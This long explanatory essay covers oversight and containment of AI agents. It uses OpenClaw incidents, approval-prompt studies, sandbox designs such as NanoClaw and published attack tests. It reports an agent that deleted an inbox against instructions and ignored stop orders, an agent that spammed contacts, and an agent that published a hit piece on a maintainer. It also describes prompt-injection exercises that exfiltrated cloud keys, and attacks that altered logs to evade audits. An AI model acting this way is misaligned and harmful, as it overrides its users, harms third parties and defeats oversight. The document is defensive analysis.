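When a harmful skill gets past the scanners, or an agent misunderstands its task, the user may be the only one who can still stop it. Users can give the agent instructions in advance or approve its actions one at a time. In 2026 an advance instruction failed in public, and a large test found that people approve most of the dangerous commands they are asked about.

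### What Summer Yue told her agent

In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, asked her OpenClaw agent to check an e-mail inbox and suggest what to archive or delete. The story spread fast, partly because her job is to make AI systems do what people intend. According to her posts on X, which Willison (2026) reproduced, her request included the instruction "don't action until I tell you to".

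The agent started deleting anyway. Her screenshot shows it preparing to trash everything older than 15 February that was not on a list of messages to keep. At 6.00 pm Yue asked what it was doing. Over the next three minutes she wrote "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW", but the agent carried on. She couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini that hosted it and killed the processes by hand, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*.

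Some accounts made the damage sound slightly worse than the screenshot suggests. *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’* (Ahmed, 2026) quotes the researcher Kate Crawford telling a conference that the agent "deleted her entire inbox". The commands excluded recent mail and the keep list, and mail services usually let people recover messages from the trash for a while. But Yue had asked only for suggestions and had not given the agent permission to delete anything.

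### Why the instruction did not hold

Yue blamed compaction. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and everything the agent reads counts towards the limit. When a conversation gets close to the limit, OpenClaw replaces the older messages with a summary and keeps the recent ones. The full conversation stays on disk, but the model continues from the summary. Yue's real inbox was big enough to trigger this, and she concluded that the summary had left out her instruction.

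She called it a rookie mistake, which seems a little harsh, because she had tested the arrangement first. The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* reports that it had worked well on a test inbox for weeks, which earned her trust. The test inbox was too small to cause compaction. To design a better test, she would have had to know that a long conversation could erase an instruction.

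According to OpenClaw's documentation, the platform reminds the agent to save important notes to its memory files before compaction. This only helps if the model recognises that a request such as Yue's is important. After the incident, the agent told her it would make her request a permanent rule, and it edited MEMORY.md, whose contents survive compaction. If Yue had put the rule there at the start, the agent would probably not have lost it.

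It would still have been only text, though, which a model can ignore. If Yue had connected the agent through an account key that allowed reading but not deleting, the mail service would have blocked every deletion, whatever the summary had left out. An approval prompt for commands would also have paused the agent before the first deletion, but operators have to turn such prompts on in OpenClaw.

The same difference between text and software affected her attempts to stop the agent. Commenters told Yue that OpenClaw has a hard-coded response to a plain "stop". Her longer messages apparently didn't match it, so the model interpreted them as ordinary conversation. Release 2026.2.24 added "stop openclaw" (with or without exclamation marks), the exact message "do not do that", and stop words in several other languages, so two of Yue's three orders would now work.

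The third, "Stop don't do anything", may still fail, because the developers still require the message to contain nothing but a recognised phrase. This rule keeps a request like "stop the newsletter on Friday" from halting the agent. But a person in a panic is unlikely to remember which phrases count, and a large stop button would serve her better.

OpenClaw's *Prompt injection* advises operators to keep enforced limits for "anything whose blast radius you would not accept on a bad day", where "blast radius" means the damage a failure could do. Most people would include their e-mail.

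### What a 93 percent approval rate shows

Software enforces approval prompts, so the agent can't lose them in a summary, but the protection depends on the person who answers. The best measurements come from Claude Code, Anthropic's commercial coding agent, which at first could read files freely but had to ask before changing a file, running a command or using the network. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93 percent of these prompts, and its later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives 97 percent.

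Neither figure is a good measure of how carefully people read the prompts. Most requests in a coding session are probably harmless, such as a request to run a test. If five in every 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.5 percent and someone who never read a word would approve 100 percent, so their approval rates would be almost the same.

The rise in the approval rate from 93 to 97 percent doesn't show that users grew careless, because the reports may cover different users and periods, and people had also been changing which prompts they saw. By June 2026, nearly half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt. Sixty-two percent had either used the mode that skips prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for terminal commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with prompts off. These figures are better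 evidence of annoyance than the approval rate, because they record what people did to avoid being asked.

Anthropic also reports that users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude Code submits for approval, against 3 percent of individual permission requests. People do seem to read requests more carefully when they contain something substantial. But a developer may reject a safe plan because she would rather do the job another way, so the comparison doesn't measure how well people notice danger.

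### One dangerous command among many

To measure that directly, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. They worked on code in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm because only the displayed text had changed.

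Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused. People caught about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

Fatigue explains much of this, but it can't be the main explanation, because five out of six people missed the command even when fresh. Some may not have understood it, and others may not have cared much because the code wasn't theirs. Developers working on their own projects could well do better. Anthropic also had a product change to justify. But even if real users caught dangerous commands three times as often as these testers, they would still approve more than half of them.

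That August, Anthropic made automated approval the default for most individual and team subscribers, after a software check blocked 89 percent of the same commands.

A company can run a similar test on its own staff. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends recording how long reviewers take and how often they reject or edit a proposal. It also recommends planting proposals that are wrong but harmless, with the action blocked in advance, to see who notices. If approval turns out to be a formality, the agent is working with more autonomy than the company's policy allows. A household has no one to run such a test, so an owner like Marta would find out only from an accident.

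### Prompts that people cannot judge

Accident reports suggest that the wording of permission prompts matters as well as their frequency. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt contained too little information for the user to decide; some reports involved both problems. The reports cover only accidents that happened, so they can't show how often prompts prevented one.

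One of its examples is a request to run "python3 setup.py", which looks like a routine installation but starts a script that the prompt doesn't show.

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares what different products show users when asking for permission. Some ask only "Allow this action?", so the user has to guess what the action is. Many show the raw command, which a programmer may be able to judge but most other people can't. Previews of file changes and plain-language plans are much more informative, but few products use them for individual commands.

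Anthropic reached a similar conclusion when it designed Claude Cowork, an agent for office work. *How we contain Claude across products* argues that nobody should expect an office worker to judge a shell command that finds and deletes temporary files. For such users, Anthropic prefers a fixed boundary that doesn't depend on how they answer permission prompts.

OpenClaw's users include programmers and people like Marta. If a prompt read "Delete 2,300 messages from before 15 February?", she would know how to answer. Writing such a prompt is fairly easy for a tool that does one thing, like deleting mail. It is much harder for a general terminal command, because the platform would first have to work out everything the command would do.

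### Asking less often

The surest way to reduce prompts is to make more actions safe enough not to need one. In October 2025 Anthropic added an enforced workspace boundary to Claude Code. The agent can change files only in its working folder and contact only approved sites, and it asks the user when it needs anything else. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reports that this cut the number of prompts by 84 percent in the company's own use.

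Other users' work may need outside access more often than Anthropic's, so their reduction could be smaller. The figure also measures prompts, not accidents, and doesn't show that anyone reads the remaining 16 more closely. But the boundary protects files outside the folder whether or not the user is paying attention, though the agent can still do plenty of damage inside it.

A boundary also helps when the user has been fooled. In an internal exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher e-mailed an employee instructions to paste into Claude Code. They looked like ordinary setup steps, but one was to read the employee's cloud access keys and send them to an outside address. The agent did so in 24 of 25 runs. To the agent, the request appeared to come from the employee, and a person who trusts a colleague's instructions is likely to approve the resulting permission prompts. Anthropic concluded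 that only limits on file and network access would reliably have stopped the transfer.

### How people decide what to allow

Phones had an earlier version of this problem. Android at first listed an app's permissions at installation, when most people just wanted the app, and later began asking about sensitive permissions when the app needed them. A phone user can usually decide once whether an app may use the camera. But an agent's owner may never have seen its next command before, and what that command means depends on the task.

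*Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) took several personal factors, such as how much people care about privacy, from research on those older platforms and tested them on agents. According to the summary in *PrivacySIM* (2026), 203 American adults imagined having a personal assistant in 2049 that asked for their data for tasks such as planning a trip or helping with banking. They could answer yes or no, and either make the answer permanent or have the assistant ask again. Five of the 20 permission questions included data the task didn't need, so the answers also cover mistaken requests.

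People disagreed on most requests. The same person would also share her location with one app for one purpose and refuse it to another. The participants were answering questions about an imaginary assistant, and people may be less careful when hurrying to book a real flight. Even so, the study makes it hard to believe any single default could match what everyone wants.

A user could instead write standing rules before the agent starts. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) sets up a comparison of this approach with two others, using a simulated day of 18 actions, from sorting an inbox to finishing travel plans. One group allows or denies each action, another lets the assistant proceed unless it is unsure, and the third sets rules first. The session takes about 15 minutes, long enough to compare the approaches among new users but too short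 to show the boredom that builds up over weeks.

Rules let the owner decide once, when she isn't in the middle of something else, but they can be far too broad. Many rules that Claude Code users wrote allow any program in Python or another common language to run, which is nearly the same as allowing everything.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), based on interviews and a follow-up survey, found that software practitioners weigh the scope of a request, its risk, the task and the environment. How closely they watch the agent also depends on how much they trust it, how much time they have and how tired they are. They want to know whether they can undo an action and work out later what happened.

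The study recommends that permission systems separate what an agent may do from what the user asked for. Yue's agent had access to delete mail, but she had asked it only for suggestions. A system that recorded both could have stopped the first deletion even though the access was valid.

Experienced users seem to move away from approving each step. Anthropic found that they approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but also interrupt the agent more often. This is a sensible way to supervise a long task if the user notices trouble early and the agent stops when told to. Yue noticed within minutes but couldn't interrupt the agent. A user who is asleep or running several agents at once may not notice at all.

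### A hundred routine prompts or two important ones

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats a person's attention as a limited resource. It compares a system that asks its reviewer to approve five actions a day with one that asks for 500 approvals, and argues that by the three-hundredth routine approval the reviewer will keep clicking, so a malicious request would go through. An attacker could exploit this by having the agent make many harmless requests first. The paper's results come from modelling, not from observing people, but they fit the decline that Anthropic measured in its testers.

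Suppose Marta's agent takes 100 routine actions a day, such as opening a file or checking the calendar, and two consequential ones, such as deleting a batch of messages or paying a bill. Over 100 days it takes 200 consequential actions, and suppose ten are mistakes. The first catch rate below is how Anthropic's testers did late in a session, and the second is how they did early in one. The third is an assumption about how Marta might do if the prompt stated the action's effect in plain words.

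| | Ask about all 102 actions | Ask only about the two | Ask only about the two, in plain words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to read them properly | 34 minutes a day, at 20 seconds each | 2 minutes, at a minute each | 2 minutes, at a minute each |
| Chance that she refuses a mistake | 5% | 17% | 80% (assumed) |
| Mistakes caught out of ten | 0.5 | 1.7 | 8 |

Asking Marta for permission less often would more than triple the number of mistakes she catches, but she would still miss eight out of ten. Most of the gain in the example comes from prompts she can understand, and that figure needs to be checked. The first column may also be too pessimistic, because Marta would answer her prompts over a whole day, while the testers answered theirs in one sitting.

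The platform also has to identify which two actions matter. If it classified three of the ten mistakes as routine, Marta would never see them. She would catch about 80 percent of the other seven, or between five and six, which is still far more than she would catch by approving everything with little attention.

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a way to sort actions by how much damage they could do and whether anyone can undo them. The software first blocks whatever the operator has forbidden, then allows whatever is known to be low-risk, and sends the rest to a person. Crude categories will block a lot of harmless work, and very fine ones take constant effort to maintain.

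By these tests, an agent should need no prompt to archive a message, since Marta can move it back, but should need one to delete it permanently. An agent that could only archive would have spared Yue most of her trouble without prompting her.

### When the owner should decide

The best argument for prompts is that some decisions depend only on what the owner wants. A scanner can't determine whether Marta still needs her late mother's e-mails, or whether she would rather pay a disputed bill than argue about it. Software that makes these decisions for her may be right on average and still be wrong about her. The differences among the 203 adults partly support this argument.

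Prompts also suit actions that are rare and hard to reverse. A minute's delay does little harm before an agent sends money or wipes a disk, and the owner is likely to read a question more carefully if she sees it only once a month. Anthropic, which has moved most routine approvals to software, still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

Developers shouldn't use permission prompts to make users responsible for risks they can't judge. Crawford used the phrase "accountability laundering" for the way companies blame an algorithm when something goes wrong. Blaming the person who clicked "approve" could serve much the same purpose. If the prompt was the eightieth that day and showed only a line of code, her click is poor evidence that she agreed to the result.

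Yue's case was easy by comparison. She was awake and watching, and she had told the agent that she wanted to be asked. One enforced prompt before the first deletion, showing how many messages would be deleted, would very likely have been enough to prevent the loss.

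## NanoClaw and enforcement outside the agent

Yue's agent could lose her instruction because it was only text in the agent's context. NanoClaw, an open agent platform by the programmer Gavriel Cohen, puts its main limits in software outside the agent, where the agent can't edit or lose them. In *Don't trust AI agents*, Cohen (2026) argues that developers should assume an agent may be malicious. He thinks better permission checks are the wrong remedy, because an agent that is trying to get around them can find ways to do so.

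Cohen wrote NanoClaw in reaction to OpenClaw. In NanoClaw's introduction on GitHub, he says he "wouldn't have been able to sleep" if he had given software he didn't understand full access to his life. The repository dates from 31 January 2026 and had 14,553 stars by 25 February, according to *NanoClaw architecture*, a set of personal notes. Cohen now runs NanoCo, which has raised $12 million to provide assistants for teams, so he has a commercial interest in comparisons with OpenClaw.

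### What enters the container

According to NanoClaw's security documentation, its developers assume that prompt injection will eventually succeed. They therefore try to minimize what an agent could do if an attacker had written its instructions.

When a message arrives, a process on the owner's machine checks the sender and finds the right agent group, a set of conversations that share files, memory and access to accounts. If the conversation has no container running, the process starts one. According to NanoClaw's *Container lifecycle*, the whole agent runs inside the container, including a browser, a command line and the software that calls the model, which is Claude Code by default. The process removes the container when the conversation becomes idle and starts a new one when the next message arrives.

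The agent can open the conversation's folder, the group's workspace and some read-only shared program code. It can't open the owner's home folder or login keys, and it can't control Docker, which it could otherwise use to start a less restricted container. It can read its own configuration but not change it.

To share another folder, an owner has to list it in a file that no container can reach. Without that file, NanoClaw shares no extra folders. It also refuses to share folders that usually hold secrets, even if the owner lists them, and shares the rest read-only unless the owner has allowed writing.

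An agent's changes can persist after its container is gone, because the group's workspace stays on the host and the agent can write to it. Cohen's February claim that nothing an agent does can persist is therefore too strong. According to NanoClaw's *Self modification*, the agent can freely edit its memory and standing instructions, and these edits leave no approval record. If a hostile e-mail gets the agent to save a bad instruction, every later conversation in the group starts with it.

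The developers have corrected a similar overstatement in NanoClaw's *Security model*. They first wrote that a compromised agent could damage at most one session. They now write that the damage can extend up to the whole agent group, since its sessions share files and can read each other's transcripts. An owner who puts a family chat and a work chat in the same group therefore gets hardly any separation between them, even though each runs in its own container.

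### Keys that stay outside

An agent needs account keys to read mail or use a calendar, and a thief who copies a key can keep using it from anywhere. NanoClaw keeps these keys in a vault, a separate program on the host. In a standard installation, the vault comes from the OneCLI project.

To read a Gmail message, the agent sends a request with a placeholder where the key should be. The request goes to the vault, which checks that this agent group may use the account, swaps the placeholder for the real key and forwards the request to Gmail. The agent receives the message without ever having the key. If the vault isn't available, NanoClaw doesn't start the container.

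This would have helped against the ClawHub skill that stole the file where OpenClaw kept its keys, because the file would have contained only placeholders. It doesn't stop a manipulated agent from using the account while the agent has access. For sensitive accounts, the owner can make the vault hold each request until an administrator approves it. A request fails if nobody answers it, according to NanoClaw's page on credentials.

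NanoClaw tells programs in the container to send their traffic through the vault, but by default a program can ignore this and connect to the internet directly. The owner can prevent this with a setting that makes the vault the container's only connection. The developers leave the setting off by default because some tools can't work through the vault. With the default settings, a manipulated agent can't steal a key, but it can send anything in its workspace to any website.

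### How NanoClaw is extended

NanoClaw's core has no connectors for services such as Telegram. Owners add them through skills, which in NanoClaw are usually instructions for changing the platform's own code. According to NanoClaw's page on skills, an owner who wants Telegram asks a coding agent such as Claude Code to carry out the Telegram skill. The coding agent copies the connector from a branch that the maintainers control, adds a line that loads it, installs a specified version of one library and runs a test.

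Owners get code only for the services they use, and the maintainers must accept each connector before anyone can install it this way. ClawHub, by contrast, takes skills from anyone who passes its automated checks. But NanoClaw's coding agent works on the host, outside any container, and can change the code that sets up the containers. A mistake there could weaken every other limit. As a safeguard, Cohen relies on owners to review the new code before it goes in, which is hard for anyone who isn't a programmer.

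An administrator has to approve before the agent in the container can add software permanently or connect to a new tool server (a program that offers extra tools). The agent can still install a package in its workspace for a single session without approval. The approval step therefore controls lasting changes to the agent's environment, and the container has to limit what the agent's code can do during a session.

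Cohen also argues that people can't trust code they can't read. In February he put NanoClaw at about 3,000 lines and OpenClaw at about 400,000, and wrote that a competent developer could review all of NanoClaw in an afternoon. NanoClaw's website now lists about 29,300 lines against OpenClaw's 434,453 but still gives an afternoon as the review time, which would mean reading about two lines a second for four hours. The count also excludes Claude Code, Docker and the vault, on which NanoClaw depends heavily. Still, NanoClaw's own code is much smaller than OpenClaw's, so a security company could audit it much more thoroughly.

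### OpenClaw's sandbox compared

OpenClaw can also use containers, but its sandbox is off by default. An operator can turn it on for every session, or only for group chats and other sessions outside the main one. The table compares NanoClaw's defaults with OpenClaw's standard sandbox when it is turned on.

| | NanoClaw by default | OpenClaw with the sandbox on |
|---|---|---|
| What runs inside | The whole agent | The agent's tools; the gateway stays on the host |
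| Number of containers | One per active session | One per agent, or one per session if the operator prefers |
| Extra folders | None until the owner lists them, then read-only | Those the operator adds, writable unless marked read-only |
| Network | Open | None |
| Account keys | The vault adds them to requests | The sandbox doesn't receive skills' keys |
| Running commands on the host | No such mode | An "elevated" mode for permitted senders |

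OpenClaw's sandbox is stricter about the network, so online skills such as Marta's calendar skill stop working. NanoClaw's vault lets the agent use an online account without holding the key, so the owner has less reason to weaken the container.

The elevated mode is the weakest part of OpenClaw's design. According to OpenClaw's *Sandbox vs tool policy vs elevated*, this mode runs commands outside the sandbox, and one form of it also skips approval prompts. The operator decides which senders may use it. But if a permitted sender asks the agent to read a hostile page, text on the page might cause the model to request an elevated command. Operators can prevent this by giving users a role that requires the sandbox. Elevated commands then fail, and if the sandbox can't start, everything else fails too.

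OpenClaw also has a tool policy, which allows or removes tools by name. Removing the tool for writing files doesn't make the agent read-only if it still has the tool for running commands, because a command can write files too. OpenClaw's developers warn about this in the same guide.

According to OpenClaw's current sandbox guide, each agent gets its own container by default, and sharing one is an option. Cohen's claim that all OpenClaw agents share one container even with the sandbox on is therefore wrong, at least for OpenClaw as now documented.

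He also wrote that an agent can't escape a container regardless of configuration. But containers share the host's kernel, the core of the operating system. Anthropic's advice on running agents warns that a kernel flaw could in theory let a program out, and suggests a separate virtual machine for anyone who needs stronger isolation. NanoClaw had no built-in option for this as of October 2026, according to its guide to tightening its settings. For a household the risk is probably minor, since an attacker can write a persuasive e-mail far more easily than find a kernel flaw.

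### Treating the agent like a user of an operating system

Pirch and colleagues describe a more general form of NanoClaw's approach, comparing agent platforms with operating systems part by part. The model corresponds to an untrusted user, the platform's core to the kernel, and the model's context to memory. Skills correspond to programs, and tools to the system calls that programs use to request services from the kernel.

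Several existing protections could be applied to agent platforms with little change. An operating system makes programs reach files through a narrow set of system calls, and a platform could similarly give its agent a fixed set of tools that no skill can replace. Phones grant permissions app by app, and a platform could likewise refuse a weather skill access to e-mail. Firewalls can limit outgoing connections, but on an agent platform the limit has to cover e-mail, chat and web browsing, or an attacker will use whichever channel is still open. The platform should also keep logs that allow new entries but prevent changes to old ones.

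Other protections need more work. Operating systems give each program its own memory, but an agent's tools all share one context. Pirch and colleagues suggest giving each tool call only the text it needs. None of the four platforms they studied does this deliberately.

A processor can mark part of its memory as data and refuse to run anything stored there. This protection has no good equivalent yet for language models, because nobody can reliably mark an e-mail as data so that a model never follows instructions in it.

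The researchers tried 16 attacks on OpenClaw, IronClaw, Nanobot (a deliberately small platform) and NemoClaw, but not on NanoClaw. Each platform ran in a virtual machine, which they reset before every test. A monitor in the machine's kernel recorded what the agent did, so they didn't have to rely on the agent's own account. An attack counted as successful if it worked at least once in three tries. They used the recommended default settings where they could, and turned on Nanobot's sandbox because its developers recommend it.

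The table gives the number of successful attacks out of those that applied to each platform.

| Aim of the attack | OpenClaw | IronClaw | Nanobot | NemoClaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run injected commands or downloaded programs | 2 of 2 | 0 of 1 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Cross between users, skills or memory | 5 of 5 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Reach the platform's code, settings or secrets | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
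| Message strangers or open any website | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Alter logs or evade an audit | 2 of 2 | 1 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 2 of 2 |
| Total | 16 of 16 | 7 of 12 | 7 of 15 | 11 of 16 |

The third row is the best evidence for enforcement outside the agent. The three platforms with a working sandbox stopped nearly all of these attacks, while OpenClaw, which ran without one, stopped none. NemoClaw stopped four of the five without changing the OpenClaw program it contains. According to NVIDIA's *How do I prevent an AI coding agent from reading my SSH* (2026), NemoClaw sets its file limits when it creates the sandbox, and the agent can't change them afterwards.

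The sandboxes did little to stop the other attacks. On all four platforms, an attacker could read another user's data and get the agent to message a stranger. In both cases the agent used access it was supposed to have. NanoClaw would probably stop a user in one agent group from reading another group's files, but not from reading the files of other users in the same group.

OpenClaw failed to stop any of the 16 attacks, but in 11 of them the attacker was someone who already had permission to message the agent. OpenClaw's developers would probably close many reports of these attacks as outside their trust model. The test also used an April version with the sandbox off, so it doesn't measure how well OpenClaw's sandbox works.

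The model also mattered more than the researchers' summary suggests. The main test used Qwen3.5, an open-weight model. When the researchers repeated the attacks on OpenClaw with GPT-5.5 and the same wording, only five of the 16 worked, though they reasonably reply that a more skilful attacker would rewrite the prompts. On IronClaw, six of the original seven still worked with GPT-5.5. Because the same model refused most attacks on one platform and very few on another, an owner can't count on its refusals.

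### A governance architecture in four layers

*Governance Architecture for Autonomous Agent Systems* (Ge, 2026) examines OpenClaw's source code as of 5 March and identifies four gaps. The limits in SOUL.md work only if the model follows them. Skill authors declare their skills' permissions, and nothing checks those declarations against what the skills do. File access controls are too coarse for an operator to give a skill access to the project folder but not to the agent's memory. The agent can also rewrite the logs, so investigators may not be able to rely on them after an attack.

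Pirch and colleagues later confirmed the problem with logs in practice. They altered or deleted log contents on every platform except Nanobot.

Ge proposes four layers of protection:

| Layer | What it does | Ge's rating of OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | The operating system limits files and programs | Partial, because it is optional |
| Intent check | A second model compares each risky tool call with the user's task | None |
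| Limited passes | Each agent gets a short-lived pass for its current subtask only | None |
| Permanent log | The system records every tool call where nobody can edit it | Partial |

The rating for the second layer seems harsh, since OpenClaw had rules for permitted commands in March, though they often failed. But those rules checked only whether a command was allowed. Ge wants the platform to check whether the command fits the task, and such a check might have stopped the deletions in Yue's inbox.

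Most of Ge's measurements concern this intent check. The test set has 1,081 tool calls, written in Chinese and machine-translated into English. Five language models acting as judges stopped 93 to 98.5 percent of the malicious calls that came from injected text or poisoned documents. They did worse on malicious skills, where the better-balanced judges stopped 75 to 94 percent. Older and smaller language classifiers stopped fewer than 10 percent of the injected and poisoned calls.

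The judges also block harmless calls. The best local model blocked about 10 to 20 percent of them. Ge reduced this by having a small model check each call first and a stronger one, GPT-4o-mini, confirm. Together they stopped about 92 percent of attacks and blocked between 1.9 and 6.7 percent of harmless calls. If an agent made 1,000 calls and ten were attacks, the pair would stop about nine attacks and interrupt between 19 and 66 harmless actions. An owner who had to review these interruptions would probably soon treat them like any other routine prompt.

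In a test of all four layers on 100 samples, the system stopped 96 percent of attacks and typically took about 980 milliseconds per call. The sandbox, the passes and the log accounted for only about 18 milliseconds of that. Ge's prototype used a lighter sandbox than the paper recommends for real use, so these layers may take longer in practice, but speed is still a poor reason to leave them out.

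Unlike the other layers, the intent check depends on a model's interpretation, which is the weakness Ge criticises in SOUL.md. The judge model sees only the proposed action and the original task, so it reads less of an attacker's text than the agent does, but an attacker could still write the action to look innocent. Ge tested only attackers who know nothing about the judge and don't adapt to it, so the 92 percent is a best case. The check is useful as an extra filter, but the sandbox still has to contain the agent when the check fails.

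### An e-mail assistant with a short list of recipients

Suppose Marta wants an agent that can read her mail and draft replies, but can send messages only to Leo's father, Leo's school and her accountant. The agent runs in a container, and the key to her mailbox stays outside it. A small program on the host offers the agent three functions: read a message, save a draft and send a message. Before sending anything, the program checks every recipient, including cc and bcc, against a list the agent can't edit. The container can reach this program and the company that hosts the model, but nothing else on the internet.

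NanoClaw's vault can't apply the list on its own. According to OneCLI, its rules cover a request's website, path and type, but not its contents, which is where a message's recipients are listed. The vault could block all sending or ask Marta every time. OpenClaw's tool policy can remove a tool for sending mail but doesn't check who a message is for. So somebody has to write the small program.

| What the agent tries to do | Result |
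|---|---|
| Tell the school that Leo is ill | Sent |
| Answer a plumber who has written for the first time | Saved as a draft for Marta |
| Look up train times before replying to a friend | Blocked, as it can't open websites |
| Cancel a newsletter through a link | Blocked, for the same reason |
| Delete old messages | Blocked, as the program has no such function |
| Follow hidden text and forward bank statements to a stranger | Blocked |
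| Follow hidden text and forward bank statements to the school | Sent |
| Follow hidden text and ask the accountant to pay a false invoice | Sent |

The design prevents the most likely theft, in which a stranger writes to Marta and the agent replies with her private mail. It also prevents the kind of accident Yue had. Both protections work even if the model doesn't detect a problem.

If the agent writes 40 messages a week and 30 go to people on the list, Marta has to spend time reading and sending the other ten drafts herself. She can judge a draft much more easily than a terminal command, but she still has to check each one because hidden instructions could have added a false account number or a bad link.

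Losing web access is more annoying, and Marta will be tempted to restore it. If she did, the list of recipients would protect very little, because a manipulated agent could put the text of a bank statement into a web address and open it, sending the statement to whoever ran that site. Marta could safely allow a railway's timetable site, but not the whole web.

She also has to manage the list herself. An attacker could pretend to be the school and announce a new address, so the agent shouldn't be able to add one based only on an e-mail.

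### The objection that useful agents need dangerous access

Willison's "lethal trifecta" is an agent's access to private data, exposure to content from strangers and ability to send information out. According to Palo Alto Networks' *OpenClaw (formerly Moltbot, Clawdbot) May Signal the Next AI Security Crisis*, OpenClaw has all three, and its memory adds to the danger because instructions hidden in a forwarded message can still be there a week later. *Defensible Design for OpenClaw* (2026) similarly attributes the risk to the combination of untrusted input, autonomy, extensions and privileged access in a single loop.

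The objection to isolation is that people want agents because they combine these abilities. An e-mail assistant has to read private mail, handle many messages from strangers, and reply. Removing any of the three would make Marta's assistant much less useful, but if she keeps them all, an attacker can exploit the combination whatever container the agent runs in. On this view, isolation only lets her choose between a safer agent and a more useful one.

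NanoClaw's developers largely concede this. They write that "anything the agent can legitimately do, it can do while manipulated", and list what a compromised agent could still do, including leaking a conversation to another chat it serves and spending money through its accounts. Their defaults leave the network open, which shows how strong the pressure is to keep agents useful, even in a project founded on distrust of them.

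But the objection ignores how much of each ingredient is present, which matters a great deal. On an OpenClaw gateway with default settings, one hostile e-mail could make the agent send anyone in the world every file that Marta's user account can open. It could also make the agent delete her files or install a program. With the e-mail assistant, the same message could expose her mail only to three recipients she chose. The attacker would get nothing unless he could also read one of their mailboxes, and the school would probably call Marta if it received a bank statement. The false invoice is the more serious remaining risk, and Marta could reduce it by taking the accountant off the list and sending messages to the accountant herself.

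A user can also divide the work between two agents. One reads her mail but can't browse, while the other browses but can't access her mail or files. They sometimes have to exchange information, which can contain hidden instructions. NanoClaw lets an administrator hold every message from one agent to another until somebody approves it. This is practical for occasional messages, but it would be tiresome if the agents had to communicate constantly.

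Isolation improves the trade-off without removing it. Marta gives up web links and immediate replies to strangers, and in return the worst likely outcome shrinks from losing nearly everything on her computer to an embarrassing or expensive e-mail. That seems worthwhile for most people.

NanoClaw's developers still leave it to the operator to decide what each agent needs. Companies can assign staff to this. When OpenAI announced that it would buy Ona, which provides cloud environments for agents, it listed what organisations need to control: where agents run, what they can access, how far their credentials extend, how the system logs their activity and how people review their work. Marta would have to do all of that herself in the evening. She would be much more likely to have a narrow e-mail assistant if the platform offered a ready-made one and she only had to fill in the list of recipients.

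## Harm to people who did not install the agent

Containers and approval prompts mainly protect the person who runs the agent. Under OpenClaw's trust model, that person decides what the agent can reach and accepts the risk. But agents also send messages, open accounts and publish content, and the people affected may never have agreed to any of it. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (2026) lists "whose consent is counted" among the ethical questions the platform raises.

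Sometimes the harm is only a nuisance. Bloomberg Law's *AI Agent Goes Rogue, Spamming OpenClaw User With 500 Messages* (2026) reports that Chris Boyd, a software engineer who had chosen to try OpenClaw, gave his agent access to iMessage. The agent sent more than 500 messages to him and his wife, and also spammed random contacts.

### Two profiles on MoltMatch

MoltMatch is an experimental dating site where AI agents look for partners on people's behalf. The Star's *Hot bots* (2026), an AFP report, describes how an OpenClaw agent created a MoltMatch profile for its user, Jack Luo, and started screening possible dates. Luo, a 21-year-old student in California, had told the agent to join Moltbook, a social network for agents, and other platforms because he wanted to explore what it could do.

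A dating site is a platform, so the agent arguably followed Luo's instructions, but most people given the same errand would have asked him first. Although Luo was looking for a partner, he said the profile didn't show who he really was. He hadn't yet had a match, but anyone who matched with him would have been responding to a description he had neither written nor approved.

AFP also found a profile for "June Wu", the site's third "most wanted", with nine matches. The profile used photographs of June Chong, a freelance model in Malaysia who had no AI agent and didn't use dating apps. She told AFP that she felt very vulnerable and wanted the profile taken down.

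AFP established that the photographs were Chong's but not who had used them. Andy Chun, a professor at Hong Kong Polytechnic University, thought a person had probably linked an agent to a fake X account with Chong's pictures, since the site let agents only swipe, match, message and tip. If he is right, a person impersonated Chong, and the agent made it easier to keep the false profile active. X, the site and Nectar AI, the company behind it, had not replied to AFP's requests for comment by the time of publication.

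### The attack on a matplotlib maintainer

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a popular Python library for drawing charts. In February 2026 a GitHub account called crabby-rathbun, which also used the name MJ Rathbun, proposed a small speed improvement. Shambaugh closed the request. The project requires a human to be involved in new code, and he had prepared this task for beginners to learn from.

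The agent replied with a comment linking to a blog post of about 1,100 words that accused Shambaugh of gatekeeping. In the comment, which Willison (2026) reproduced, it wrote, "Your prejudice is hurting matplotlib." It later posted an apology but left the attack online. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh writes that about a quarter of the comments he saw sided with the agent, mostly where people had linked directly to its blog. The count is informal, but the post clearly persuaded some readers.

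The operator came forward anonymously six days later. According to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*, the operator called the project a social experiment to test whether an autonomous agent could contribute to open-source software. They told Shambaugh that the agent ran on OpenClaw in a sandboxed virtual machine, with its own accounts. They had switched between models from several providers, so no single company could see everything the agent did.

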